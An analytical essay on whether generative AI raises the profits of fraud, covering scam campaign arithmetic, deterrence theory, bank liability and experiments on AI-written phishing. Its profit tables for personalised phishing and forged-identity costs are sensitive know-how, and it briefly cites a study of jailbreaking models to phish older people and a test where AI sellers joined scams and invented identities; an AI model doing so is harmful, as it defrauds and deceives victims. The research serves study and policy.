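2. *Barriers to entry.* AI helps people who write badly or don't speak the victim's language. But newcomers with some money could already buy their way in. Le Touz and Wòjcik, writing for the security company Infoblox, describe suppliers in Southeast Asia who sell complete kits for starting a scam operation. The list of what such an operation needs includes SIM cards, stolen social media accounts, a rigged investment site and a fast way to launder money, and a text generator provides none of these.
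3. *Ways to scale.* AI matters most here, because one operator can hold many conversations at once. This is the effect on which the case for a large rise in fraud depends.
4. *Bottlenecks.* Hughes and colleagues name administration, cash-out and the handling of customers as the dull work that keeps many cybercrime businesses small. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud communities on Dread, a darknet forum, up to January 2026. Generative AI had spread quickly through the communities that share knowledge, but had barely touched those concerned with forged identities, attacks on banks and laundering.
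5. *Weak defenders.* Filters often catch scams by spotting repeated text, and AI can reword every message. Defenders gain something too, because they can watch what people do with commercial chatbots, and guardrails add cost and delay even when criminals eventually get round them.
6. *Saturation.* AI does nothing to remove this limit and probably brings it closer, since more scammers can now approach the same people.

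People may use AI without posting about it, which weakens the Dread evidence on bottlenecks. Launderers have particular reason to be discreet. But the laundering community alone produced 1,626 posts and 9,605 comments, so some discussion of AI would probably have appeared there if it had changed the work. Sundriyal and colleagues also found little overlap between the people in the identity, execution and laundering communities. A newcomer who uses AI to write the messages would still have to find and pay these specialists.

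### The base campaign in a crowded market

The base campaign's profit of $10,500 at half a cent a contact assumed that the conversion rate stayed at 0.05%. If other scammers make the same saving and contact the same people, the rate will probably fall:

| Conversion rate | Victims per campaign | Profit at 5 cents a contact | Profit at half a cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 50 | $6,000 | $10,500 |
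| 0.035% | 35 | $1,500 | $6,000 |
| 0.025% | 25 | −$1,500 | $3,000 |

A 30% fall in conversion cancels the saving, as above, and a 50% fall leaves the scammer with half the profit they made before AI. Scammers who still pay 5 cents a contact do much worse, and at the lowest conversion rate they lose money. They would have to adopt AI or leave, even though AI has made no scammer richer.

How far the conversion rate falls depends on what potential offenders could earn elsewhere. If the marginal offender could earn $6,000 elsewhere in the same weeks, entry stops when the rate reaches 0.035%. If AI makes the work easy enough for people whose best alternative pays $3,000, entry continues until the rate reaches 0.025%.

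However, low profits for scammers do not guarantee fewer victims or small losses for the public. At the original rate, 100 campaigns find 5,000 victims. At 0.035%, finding that many takes 143 campaigns. If 43 extra campaigns are enough to push the rate down that far, the number of victims doesn't change. If it takes 100 extra campaigns, the number of victims rises to 7,000, and each scammer still makes only $6,000.

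One reason the conversion rate could fall is that people have limited savings. Someone who loses everything to one scammer has nothing left for the next, and the money available to steal is replaced only as fast as people save, inherit or sell a house. This limit matters less for small thefts, since someone who loses $500, the median loss, may well have money left.

The other reason is wariness, and Squire's marketplace test gives some idea of how much it could matter. Three of the four types of simulated buyer paid in 87% to 92% of the conversations where the AI seller went along with the scam. The fourth, a guarded buyer who wanted evidence that the seller was a real and findable person, paid in only 21%. If exposure to AI scams makes more people behave like the guarded buyer, scams will succeed much less often. But several of the AI sellers sometimes invented an identity, which often satisfied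 the guarded buyer, so caution protects people less when it relies on details that software can make up.

Some of this wariness may already exist. Members of the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied complained that romance-scam victims had become more suspicious, and that some preferred chatbots' company. Suspicion still hurts scammers even when conversation is cheap. In Satyam and colleagues' simulation, the scammer's average earnings fell steadily as the share of AI agents posing as victims rose, and turned negative somewhere above 55%. That threshold depends on the simulation's costs, since 99.95% of the people contacted in the base campaign pay nothing. The agents also collect account details, which an ordinary suspicious person does not.

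### Whether AI loosens the limits themselves

Those who expect a large rise in fraud can accept most of this reasoning and still disagree with its conclusion. Herley and Florêncio hold the harvest curve fixed as the cost of effort falls, but AI may also raise the curve. Translation lets scammers reach people whose languages few of them could write in before, and more persuasive messages draw in people who would have ignored cruder ones. A larger pool of potential victims can support more fraud and more fraudsters, even if each fraudster ends up earning no more than in another job.

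AI might also help criminals move more stolen money by making it easier to open accounts under false names. Florêncio and Herley thought this was hard, partly because American banks required government identification and a visit to a branch. Where a bank lets people open accounts remotely, a forged document or a synthetic face might replace the visit. Hughes and colleagues found some forum discussion of using deepfakes to verify accounts, and the Cambodian network that OpenAI banned had made images of forged passports. Neither example shows that a bank was fooled.

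A more serious objection is that recruiting mules also depends on persuasion. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* describes mules whom criminals recruited through a job advertisement, a relationship, or a message promising commission for a favour. A chatbot that can persuade people to part with money can presumably persuade others to lend their accounts. If so, mules were scarce partly because persuading people was expensive, and AI would reduce both the expense and the scarcity. Criminals would still struggle to keep using the recruits' accounts, because banks freeze accounts that receive stolen money, and more mules would give banks more accounts to find.

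Finally, scammers could offset a lower conversion rate by taking more from each victim. If the rate has fallen to 0.035%, raising the average loss from $500 to $714 restores the $10,500 profit. At 0.025%, the average would have to reach $1,000. Longer conversations, cloned voices and repeated approaches could plausibly achieve this, given that the grandparent scammers went back to victims who had already paid. But this would also drain those victims' savings faster, so scammers would reach the limit on the pool sooner.

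### Evidence that would separate the two views

Both sides expect the number of scam messages to rise, so conversion rates would be much more informative. If scammers are running out of people who will fall for scams, the share of contacts that ends in a payment should fall as the number of contacts grows. Scammers know these rates best, but a messaging platform and a bank could estimate them by combining their records.

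Cash-out fees are another good test. If mules and launderers are the bottleneck, cheap content should raise their fees, because fraudsters will be competing to move more stolen money through the same accounts. If fraudsters are using AI to create false identities and recruit mules as quickly as they find victims, fees should stay level or fall while the amount of laundered money grows.

Total losses matter most to the public, but surveys measure them badly. Herley and Florêncio describe a 2006 survey for the US Federal Trade Commission in which one respondent reported losing $485,000. Analysts excluded the claim because it was inconsistent with the rest of the interview. Including it would have raised the national estimate from $15.6 billion to $27.9 billion. A year-to-year change in such an estimate may therefore reflect a handful of answers.

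Comparing kinds of fraud would avoid part of this problem. If the cost of conversation was the main limit, losses should grow fastest in scams that need a lot of talking and in countries whose languages few scammers could speak. If cash-out was the main limit, losses should follow changes in how quickly and irreversibly people can send money, whatever language the victims speak.

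## The dispute over whether punishment can keep pace

If the conversion rate holds, cheaper contacts raise the base campaign's profit from $6,000 to $10,500. Some people who want to undo that gain favor heavier penalties, some want the police to catch more fraudsters, and others would make banks, platforms and phone companies do more to prevent fraud.

With no risk of punishment, the campaign would make $12,500. Bringing its profit back to $6,000 through punishment alone would require an expected penalty of $6,500, which is 3.25 times the present $2,000. A government could raise the probability of punishment from 1% to 3.25%, raise its cost to the offender from $200,000 to $650,000, or combine smaller increases in both.

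### The case for heavier penalties

The *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025), a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced in the US House, would set maximum sentences for AI-assisted fraud of 20 years for mail fraud, wire fraud and money laundering and 30 years for bank fraud. The maximum fines would be $1 million for mail and wire fraud, $2 million for bank fraud, and $1 million or three times the sum involved, whichever is greater, for money laundering. Dunn says "Our laws must keep up" in *AI fraud bill seeks to criminalize deepfakes of federal officials* (2025), a page on Lieu's website. Lieu introduced an earlier version in 2024, and called for "harsh punishments" in MeriTalk's *House Bill Would Boost Penalties for AI-Driven Fraud*. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has proposed tougher penalties for scam calls and texts, as Cowan (2026) reports in *Florida AG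 proposes tougher penalties to target scam calls and texts*.

The federal bill would raise fines but not maximum prison terms. *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (2025), also on Lieu's site, describes it as raising both, but federal law already allows 20 years for ordinary mail and wire fraud and 30 for bank fraud.

The theory behind this approach comes from Becker. Catching more offenders requires spending on police, prosecutors and courts, while raising a fine costs almost nothing and the public receives the money. If a government halves the probability of conviction and doubles the fine, the expected penalty stays the same and policing costs less. Offenders who care only about the average penalty will commit no more offences than before, so the government can repeat the step. The cheapest policy against them is a probability of conviction "arbitrarily close to zero",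 with a penalty large enough to make up for it. The policy looks even better against offenders who dislike risk, because a tiny chance of ruin frightens them more than the expected penalty would suggest.

Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished so harshly while catching so few people. But he had reservations about this approach. He inferred that offenders like risk because they respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. If so, a moderate chance of punishment and a finite penalty generally work better. Judges and juries may also refuse to convict when the punishment seems out of proportion.

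In the base campaign, the offender makes about $10,000, and the policy calls for an expected penalty of $6,500. If the police punished one campaign in a thousand, each punishment would have to be as bad for the offender as losing $6.5 million.

### Penalties that offenders cannot pay

Hardly anyone running such a campaign could pay a fine of $6.5 million, or even $650,000. Lawyers call people who can't pay judgment-proof. Raising a fine above what the offender owns adds nothing to deterrence, because the offender can't pay the excess. The state then has to rely on prison, which harms the prisoner and also costs the public money.

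*Deterred or Detained?* presents an economic model in which prison both deters crime and keeps offenders from committing more while they are locked up. In this model, the best prison term would be zero if offenders could pay any fine, because the fine would already have discouraged every crime worth preventing. The economic case for imprisoning fraudsters therefore rests largely on their inability to pay. That case is weaker for the owner of a large scam business, who may have millions, provided that investigators can find the money.

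### Nothing more to lose

George Stigler, a Chicago economist, raised a different objection in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, reprinted as Stigler (1974). He points out that offenders choose how large a crime to commit as well as whether to commit one. A thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Such a penalty lacks what Stigler called marginal deterrence, the extra discouragement against doing extra harm.

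His condition compares what an offender gains by making each crime larger with what the offender risks. Written with this account's p for the probability of punishment and f for the penalty, it is:

**d[(1 − p)NQ]/dQ ≤ d[pNf]/dQ**

N is the number of crimes in a year and Q is the money taken in each. The left side is the extra takings from a slightly larger crime, and the right side is the extra expected penalty. If the chance of punishment, p, does not change with the size of the crime, the penalty has to rise by (1 − p)/p for each extra dollar taken, which is $9 when p is 10% and $99 when p is 1%.

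A penalty scale this steep soon reaches the legal maximum. Suppose an offender values a year of freedom at $50,000, so the 20-year maximum for wire fraud is equivalent to a $1 million loss before discounting. At a 1% chance of punishment, the scale would reach that maximum at a theft of about $10,100. The average victim of the Dominican grandparent ring lost more than that. Every larger fraud would carry the same 20 years, so the sentence would give a fraudster no reason to stop before the next victim.

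Cheap contacts make this worse because fraudsters can expand more easily. A fraudster who already faces the maximum sentence for contacting the first 100,000 people can contact the less promising list of a million, defraud another 50 people and earn $10,000 more without facing a longer sentence. To deter that, the expected penalty would have to rise by at least another $10,000, on top of the $6,500 for the first list.

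Judges can still give small frauds short sentences under a high maximum, so the objection applies mainly to mandatory terms and across-the-board increases. It is also weaker if, as Stigler expected, the state pursues large and repeated crimes more tenaciously, because the probability of punishment then grows with the size of the fraud even where the sentence cannot.

### Long sentences and impatient offenders

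A sentence of 20 years is not four times as frightening as one of five, because most of the extra years are a long way off. Polinsky and Shavell (1999), in *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence*, worked out what this does to Becker's trade-off. They measure a sentence by its disutility, the total unpleasantness of serving it. If each year in prison is equally bad and the offender discounts the future at a rate r, the disutility of s years is:

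**d(s) = c + c/(1 + r) + c/(1 + r)² + … + c/(1 + r)ˢ⁻¹**

Here c is the disutility of one year in prison. At a discount rate of 10%, doubling a sentence from five years to ten increases its discounted disutility by only 62%.

Suppose that the base campaign's $200,000 punishment is a five-year sentence. An offender who did not discount at all would need to face 16¼ years for the punishment to be 3.25 times as bad. At a discount rate of 5% the sentence has to be about 25 years. At 10% no sentence is long enough, since a term that never ended would be only 2.6 times as bad as five years. The next table gives the probability of punishment that would restore the old profit at each sentence length:

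| Sentence | No discounting | 5% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.25% | 3.25% | 3.25% |
| 10 years | 1.63% | 1.82% | 2.01% |
| 20 years | 0.81% | 1.13% | 1.45% |
| 25 years | 0.65% | 1.00% | 1.36% |
| Without end | Close to zero | 0.70% | 1.23% |

The "no discounting" column reflects Becker's argument that a long enough sentence can substitute for almost any amount of policing. With discounting, deterrence requires a minimum probability of punishment. For an offender who discounts at 10%, that minimum is above the present 1%, however long the sentence. Many criminologists believe that offenders focus more on the present than other people do, so 10% may be too low. Polinsky and Shavell use rates of 25% and 40% in some of their examples.

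Offenders' impatience also makes long sentences a poor use of public money. In one example, the offender discounts the future at 40% and the government at 5%. If the sentence is lengthened from four years to five, the probability of punishment can fall only from 30% to 27.26% without weakening deterrence. The expected prison cost per offender rises from $33,509 to $37,177, and that increase may be more than the government saves on policing.

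Apart from the effect of discounting, long sentences may lose force because the first year does most of the damage, particularly to someone with a career and a reputation. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, an offender faces a 50% chance of ten years in prison, with a disutility of 200 for the first year and 10 for each later year. The expected disutility is 145. Making the sentence 20% longer raises it to 155, while making imprisonment 20% more likely raises it to 174. The longer sentence has the larger effect on someone who finds each year harder to bear than the last. Polinsky and Shavell thought that white-collar offenders probably find the first year the worst, and that moderate sentences with a fairly high chance of capture may suit them best. This reasoning fits the manager of a call centre better than a trafficked worker or a young runner, though Polinsky and Shavell recommend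 much the same mix for young men because young men discount the future heavily.

### The case for catching more fraudsters

Becker quotes Lord Shawness, who wrote in 1965 that "certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment". The R Street Institute, an American think tank, makes a modern version of this argument in *Protecting Americans from Fraudsters and Scammers in the Age of AI*. It wants banks, police and social media companies to share reports of suspected scams in real time, and expects AI to help investigators link crypto wallets to criminals. It cites an operation in which federal agents used AI-assisted analysis to trace and seize more than $225 million from investment scams. Such seizures also reduce the share of the money that fraudsters keep, even if nobody goes to prison.

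Raising the probability of punishment costs money, and cheaper fraud increases that cost. The probability is the number of campaigns punished divided by the number run. If 100 campaigns become 200, raising it from 1% to 3.25% means going from one conviction to six or seven. If the courts keep convicting one, the probability falls to 0.5% and the expected penalty to $1,000, which makes each campaign $1,000 more profitable just as more people are considering starting one. Governments can increase a maximum sentence in one vote, but to multiply convictions they must hire, train and pay more staff and get help from the countries where the offenders live.

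Stigler warns that an agency can always raise its number of convictions by charging more people on weaker evidence, but convicting innocent people weakens deterrence, since people gain less by staying honest if honest people also go to prison. Scams involve many people who are partly innocent. Satyam and colleagues note that stolen money often passes through the accounts of unwitting people, and the rideshare drivers in the Dominican case did not know what they were carrying. Arresting such people is easy and would improve the statistics without deterring the organisers.

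### Banks, platforms and phone companies as gatekeepers

The remaining approach targets the businesses that offenders need rather than the offenders themselves. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, gave the name gatekeeper liability to the liability of private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. His examples included accountants, because some frauds are hard for their clients to commit without them. Scammers similarly need a bank account, a phone line or a social media profile.

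Huang's doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago bases the case for gatekeepers on the problems with Becker's policy. Offenders can't pay unlimited fines, marginal deterrence rules out maximum sentences for everything, and prison is expensive. The state therefore has to detect more crime, and should look for someone who can do it more cheaply. Huang sets out Kraakman's three conditions for choosing that party. It must be able to spot or stop the misconduct before the police could, and at lower cost, and it should have its own reason to try.

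Banks only partly meet these conditions. They see the payment before anyone else does and can freeze it, but in many scams the victim authorises the payment. Satyam and colleagues note that the password, device and timing then all look legitimate. They also cite a US Senate investigation into Zelle, an instant payment network that large banks own. In 2023 the three largest owner banks reimbursed victims of such scams only 12% of the time. When customers bear nearly all of the loss, a bank has little financial incentive to delay payments or annoy customers with questions. Advocates of liability want to change that. *AI Scams Threaten Seniors* (2026) reports that a US Senate hearing in July 2026 heard calls for technology companies to take responsibility too, along with proposals for a national anti-scam strategy.

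In the campaign formula, gatekeepers mainly lower k, the share that the fraudster keeps, and r, the conversion rate. Cutting k from 60% to 42% cancels the gain from AI just as multiplying the expected penalty by 3.25 would. It also avoids the difficulties with severity, because the fraudster bears the loss immediately, in every campaign instead of one in a hundred, and even while living somewhere that never extradites. Since the loss grows with the amount stolen, it discourages larger frauds as well as small ones.

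The objections concern how gatekeepers would respond. In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, Tuch (2017) notes that the law firms, accountants and investment banks that serve large companies may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing. American banks already show this pattern. According to R Street, they over-report suspicious activity because they fear penalties, filing millions of reports a year that cost $300 to $18,000 each and receive little follow-up.

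Liability can also discourage a firm from looking for misconduct. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) reviews work on employers who are liable for everything their staff do. Such a firm may monitor too little if what it discovers makes its own punishment more likely. One remedy is a negligence rule, under which the firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable steps. However, if the firm took those steps, victims bear the remaining losses.

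A gatekeeper's caution may harm other people. Huang describes a race in which each bank tightens its checks partly to send criminals to its competitors, until all of them check more than is worthwhile and the fraud has only moved. Some banks leave risky markets, as happened in the Caribbean, and cut off people who already struggle to get an account. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, sees large firms as a promising tool for regulators short of resources, but warns that bad design could give those firms broad, unaccountable authority. By Tuch's demanding test, gatekeeper liability is worth having only if, alongside punishment of the offenders, it deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives would.

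The approaches also affect one another. Huang distinguishes gatekeepers who must block misconduct from those who must report it. If the state relies on long sentences and catches fewer offenders, fewer of the blocking gatekeepers' failures come to light, and their expected liability falls. They then have less reason to be careful. A legislature that combined a 25-year sentence with bank liability could therefore end up with less deterrence than it expected. Better detection has the opposite effect, because each fraudster whom the police catch leads them back to the bank that let the money through. (For gatekeepers who only report, Huang finds that the effect of longer sentences could go either way.)

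### Fewer people to arrest

All of these calculations assume that each campaign has one offender. Large scams have involved many people, and automation reduces that number. The police can arrest or question any member of staff, or turn them into a witness. Suppose, hypothetically, that each person in a scam has a 0.5% chance of leading the police to the organiser. With 20 people involved, the organiser's chance of capture is about 9.5%. If software replaces the callers and three people remain, it is 1.5%. The probability of punishment would fall to about a sixth of its earlier level, while deterrence would require it to rise.

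Imprisonment would also prevent less fraud per prisoner. A call centre that loses the English speakers who persuade victims to pay has to find and train others before the calls resume. If software makes the calls, a jailed operator's replacement needs less skill, and everyone else who has the software can keep using it. In a trade that is easy to enter, someone new may take the prisoner's place.

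A good reply is that many of the workers whom software would replace could never be deterred, because traffickers had forced them into the work. Others, like the Attleboro runner, were replaceable long before AI. The organisers, however, choose to take part. They also tend to earn more, so they lose more from a given sentence, and they may have enough money for a large fine to hurt.

Stigler supplies the arithmetic for the rest of the reply. If the chance of conviction for one offence is p, the chance of at least one conviction in n offences is:

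**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each campaign carries a 1% chance of conviction, an organiser who runs 50 campaigns has a 39% chance of being convicted at least once, and one who runs 300 has a 95% chance. Stigler also expected the chance of conviction to rise after each arrest, as the police learn the offender's habits. An automated business that runs hundreds of campaigns might then be easier to stop than a crowd of recruits, and jailing its owner would prevent a great deal of fraud.

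However, repeated campaigns raise the risk only if p is above zero. An organiser whom no police force can reach runs no more risk after 300 campaigns than after one. The risk also depends on who runs the campaigns. If AI lets 300 newcomers run one each, each faces the original 1% risk, and the police have 300 separate cases to build. If it lets one established business run all 300, the police have one case and a reason to spend heavily on it.

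## What tests and payment data show about AI's effect on a scam's returns

The $4,500 gain that heavier penalties or stricter banks would have to cancel assumes that the cost per contact falls and the conversion rate stays the same. Researchers have measured the cost of AI-written approaches fairly well, and they have some evidence on how people respond. For ethical reasons, their experiments all stopped before anyone lost money, at a step such as clicking a link, rating trust or installing an app.

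### Emails written for one person

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people around universities who expected to receive targeted marketing emails, and randomly split them into four groups of about 25. Lightly edited ordinary spam got 12% of recipients to click. A single email that human experts wrote for their whole group got 54% to click, as did emails from an AI system that researched each person online and wrote to them individually. When a person corrected the AI system's work, 56% clicked. In groups this small, one person's click changes the rate by about four percentage points. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates.

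Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. Their software searched the web for each person's email address, summarised what it found and used the summary to write a personalised email. Of the 3,310 people who were sent one, 10.0% clicked. Two generic emails, one written by an AI model and one by a person, had click rates of 3.7% and 4.1%. A phishing researcher also wrote 100 personal emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each, and these had a click rate of 24.2%.

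Personalisation by AI raised the click rate by a factor of roughly one and a half to two in a study by Czybik and colleagues, who conclude that it nearly triples the rate. Their larger figure compares different kinds of people. Only employees with some information about themselves online could get a personalised email, while most of the generic emails went to people with none. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have such information, and on average about 6.8% clicked on the AI model's email and 4.9% on the human-written one. The lower estimate uses these click rates as its baseline, and it is rough because only about 300 people received each version.

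The gap between 54% and 10% probably has more to do with the recipients than with the software. Heiding's volunteers had signed up to receive emails, whereas the university had previously trained its staff and warned them a week ahead of the phishing exercise. The university had set its spam filter to let the test emails through, but this may not have mattered much, since the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 when the researchers ran the emails through it.

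The two trials also had different results on whether AI matches a skilled person. In the first, the experts wrote one email for 25 people, while in the second the researcher wrote to each person separately and did more than twice as well as the software. But Czybik and colleagues deliberately used small open models, and ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets in their informal trial. Stronger models have probably closed some of the gap since.

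More personal detail does not always help the scammer. In the German test, the people with the most information online clicked least on the personalized emails, at about 6% compared with 12% to 13% for everyone else. The models tended to paraphrase a long profile until little of it remained in the email. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written emails that they knew were phishing. The odds of saying they would click rose by 28% with each of three added levels of workplace detail, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious. Among those who said they would not click, fewer said they would report the email when it had more detail, which could make such campaigns harder to detect.

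Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) rated AI-written emails as somewhat more realistic than real phishing emails (4.17 against 3.77). Ratings and stated intentions show which emails people find believable, but people who are looking for phishing behave differently from people going through their inbox.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing on older people, who lose a great deal to scams. The study sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people clicked, which is 11% of the volunteers and 4.5% of the emails. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received up to three within a few days, which may have made them careful. The test included no human-written emails, so it shows that AI-written phishing works on some older people but not whether it works better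 than human-written phishing.

### A week of conversation

Gressel and colleagues compared how well an AI agent and a person could build trust over a week. They told volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked each one to text with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each for seven days. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 did so for the AI agent and four for the human. The volunteers also scored the AI agent higher on emotional trust and sent it most of their messages. A few wondered whether it was a machine, but nearly all of them decided it was not.

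If the same ratio carried over to payments, the base campaign's conversion rate would rise from 0.05% to 0.125%, and its profit from $6,000 to $28,500, even if costs didn't fall. This effect would be much larger than that of cheaper contacts.

There are several reasons to doubt that it would carry over. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who chatted as part of their normal job, so they were probably worse at this than compound workers with months of practice. The AI agent recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle game, and some people may have preferred the productivity app. The gap is also only six people. A gap that size would be unlikely by chance if everyone who did what the human asked also did what the AI agent asked, but it could easily be chance if the two groups did not overlap.

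The volunteers had also agreed to talk, so the experiment leaves out the stage at which a real scammer loses nearly everyone, because most strangers never answer a "wrong number" text. Installing a free app is also a much smaller favour than sending savings to a stranger. But the experiment does show that software can keep up a friendship for a week with people who don't suspect it, and this part of the scam occupies most of a compound's staff.

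### From a click to a loss

An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked in the Californian test told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money to a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction. After a click, the victim still has to enter a password or make a payment, the bank has to let the transaction through, and the fraudster has to cash out.

To estimate profits, Heiding and colleagues needed the share of clicks that earn the fraudster money. They found no credible figure, so they used the share of clicks in marketing that lead to a sale. Its median is 2.35%, and it ranges from 0.6% to 7.9% across industries. Multiplying this share by the click rate gives the conversion rate, r, in the campaign formula.

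The cost per contact is better known. Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 to generate 4,010 personal emails, or 3 cents each. Heiding and colleagues spent about 4 cents per email and estimated another cent for sending. Both are close to the 5 cents in the base campaign and well above the half a cent assumed for a campaign with AI. So for now, AI may help scammers more by making contacts much better at about the same cost than by making them cheaper.

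The next table applies these measurements to the base campaign, keeping the 100,000 people, the $500 loss, the 60% left after cash-out, and the $4,000 for setup and expected penalty. The generic email costs 1 cent to send, and 6.8% of people click on it. The personal AI email costs 4 cents, and 10% click. The human writer spends seven minutes on each email at $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues use, and 24.2% click.

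| Share of clicks that end in a loss | Profit, one AI email for everybody | Profit, an AI email for each person | Profit, a human email for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $7,200 | $10,000 | −$25,200 |
| 2.35% | $42,900 | $62,500 | $101,800 |
| 7.9% | $156,200 | $229,000 | $504,700 |

Personalising the emails with AI raises profit by 38% to 47%. Moving from the lowest marketing rate to the highest multiplies profit by 23, so the marketing rate matters most, but none of these experiments measured it. The lowest rate gives a conversion rate of 0.06%, close to the 0.05% in the base campaign. The highest gives 0.79%, which would mean defrauding one in 127 recipients.

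The table also gives the same value to a click on a personal email as to a click on a generic one. The personal click may be worth less because, as in Herley's account of false positives, a more believable email should attract more people who later back out. If the share of clicks that end in a loss were about a third lower for personal emails, they would bring in no more money than generic ones and would cost more.

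In the last column, cheap human labour beats the software at the two higher rates, which would fit the insiders' view that trafficked workers were still the better bargain. But those figures assume that a worker on $5.47 an hour writes as well as a phishing researcher. One person would also need nearly six years of full-time work to get through the list, while the software could do it within a week.

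Heiding and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion, that AI is always more profitable than manual phishing. Part of their result comes from counting 30 minutes of expert work for every recipient, although one email served the whole group of 25. If the half-hour is divided among the 25 recipients, the human experts make about $52 an hour instead of losing $31, at American wages and the median marketing rate, while the AI system makes $66. They argue that a single email would suit a larger and more varied group less well, which is likely, but they did not test it.

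They also estimate that building such a system takes 260 hours, worth about $16,000 at an engineer's wage. At Russian wages and the three marketing rates, a phisher would need about 2,900 to 54,000 targets to recover that cost. This favours large operations, unless somebody else builds the tool and sells it cheaply.

### Cloned voices and forged documents

The evidence on AI-generated voices, faces and documents mostly concerns whether criminals use them. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and at least three-quarters described synthetic media as part of daily work, such as brief video calls with a swapped face to reassure a target. INTERPOL reports a rise in fake kidnappings, in which criminals send relatives AI-generated pictures or videos of the supposed hostage. It also says that voice and face clones let attackers get past authentication systems, but it cites a press release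 from the security company Group-IB and gives no test results.

Criminals could sometimes beat biometric checks without generative AI. INTERPOL describes a South American group that took over victims' phone numbers to intercept security codes and ordered new credit cards in the victims' names. A technician forged fingerprints with laser equipment, and shopkeepers turned the cards into cash. AI might replace the technician, but the group would probably still need the shopkeepers to get the money.

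The useful measure for a forged document is the cost per account opened, which is the price of a forgery divided by the share that pass the bank's checks. Suppose an AI forgery costs $5 and passes one time in 50, while a real person's identity costs $100 on the black market and passes half the time. An account then costs $250 with the forgeries and $200 with the bought identities. The forgeries are cheaper only if more than 2.5% of them pass. How long the account survives also matters, because an account that the bank freezes after one transfer is worth little.

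Tests of a cloned voice should compare it with a competent actor. Without cloning voices, the Dominican callers apparently convinced hundreds of people that a grandchild was calling, so a test showing only that people believe a clone would not establish that cloning brings in more money.

### Where "4.5 times more profitable" comes from

The most quoted figure, that AI-enabled fraud is 4.5 times more profitable, comes from payment records, not an experiment. INTERPOL's only source for it is a Chainalysis blog post of 13 January 2026. Chainalysis studied cryptocurrency scams, but INTERPOL applies the result to financial fraud in general.

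The word "profitable" seems to come from the blog post, to judge by PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025*. A day after the post, the firm's head of cyber threat intelligence gave a Senate committee a more careful version. Burns Koven (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, speaks of "4.5 times more revenue per scam". Chainalysis had looked for scams whose cryptocurrency wallets had paid vendors of AI tools, many of them Chinese sellers on Telegram offering face-swap software, deepfakes and language models. It then compared them with all the scams that had no such payments:

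| | Paid an AI vendor in cryptocurrency | No such payment found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average takings per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median takings per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

These figures are takings, which are a poor guide to profit without the costs. If the base campaign makes 4.5 times as many contacts, its takings also rise to 4.5 times as much. If a contact still costs 5 cents, profit rises from $6,000 to $41,000, nearly seven times as much. If reaching so many people raises the cost to 12 cents per contact, the larger campaign's profit is $9,500, or 1.6 times the base campaign's. At 15 cents, it loses money.

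The figures also don't show that AI caused the difference, because Chainalysis compared different operations. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reads them as if they showed one operation reaching more people and defrauding more of them. Unlike a lone beginner, a large scam business has the money, staff and contacts to buy specialist software. Larger operations also make more payments of every kind, so Chainalysis has more chances to find one to an AI vendor.

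Burns Koven's own testimony supports this reading. By the same method, scams that bought phishing kits (ready-made fake websites and messages) took 688 times as much money as regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk took 238 times as much. If these ratios measured the tools' effect, a phishing kit would be worth about 150 times as much to a scammer as AI. Buying any of these things is much more likely a sign of a professional business, though a good kit surely helps too.

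Burns Koven suggests that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. Managing more victims would explain the ninefold gap in transfers, but so would having nine times the staff. As for persuasiveness, dividing daily takings by daily transfers gives about $138 a transfer for the operations with AI payments and $133 for the others. This estimate is rough because it mixes a median with an average, but it is no evidence that victims of AI-assisted scams send more money at a time.

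The comparison group must contain many AI users, which would make the measured gap smaller than the true one if AI does raise takings. Burns Koven notes that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels that don't appear on the blockchain, and every insider whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI was using ChatGPT. These figures don't show whether this bias is larger than the opposite one, although the ratios for kits and accounts suggest that differences in size account for much of the gap.

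### A comparison that would isolate AI's effect

Chainalysis's data could support a better test. It would follow the same operations over time and compare those that start paying an AI vendor with others of similar size, age and type that have not yet done so:

**effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)**

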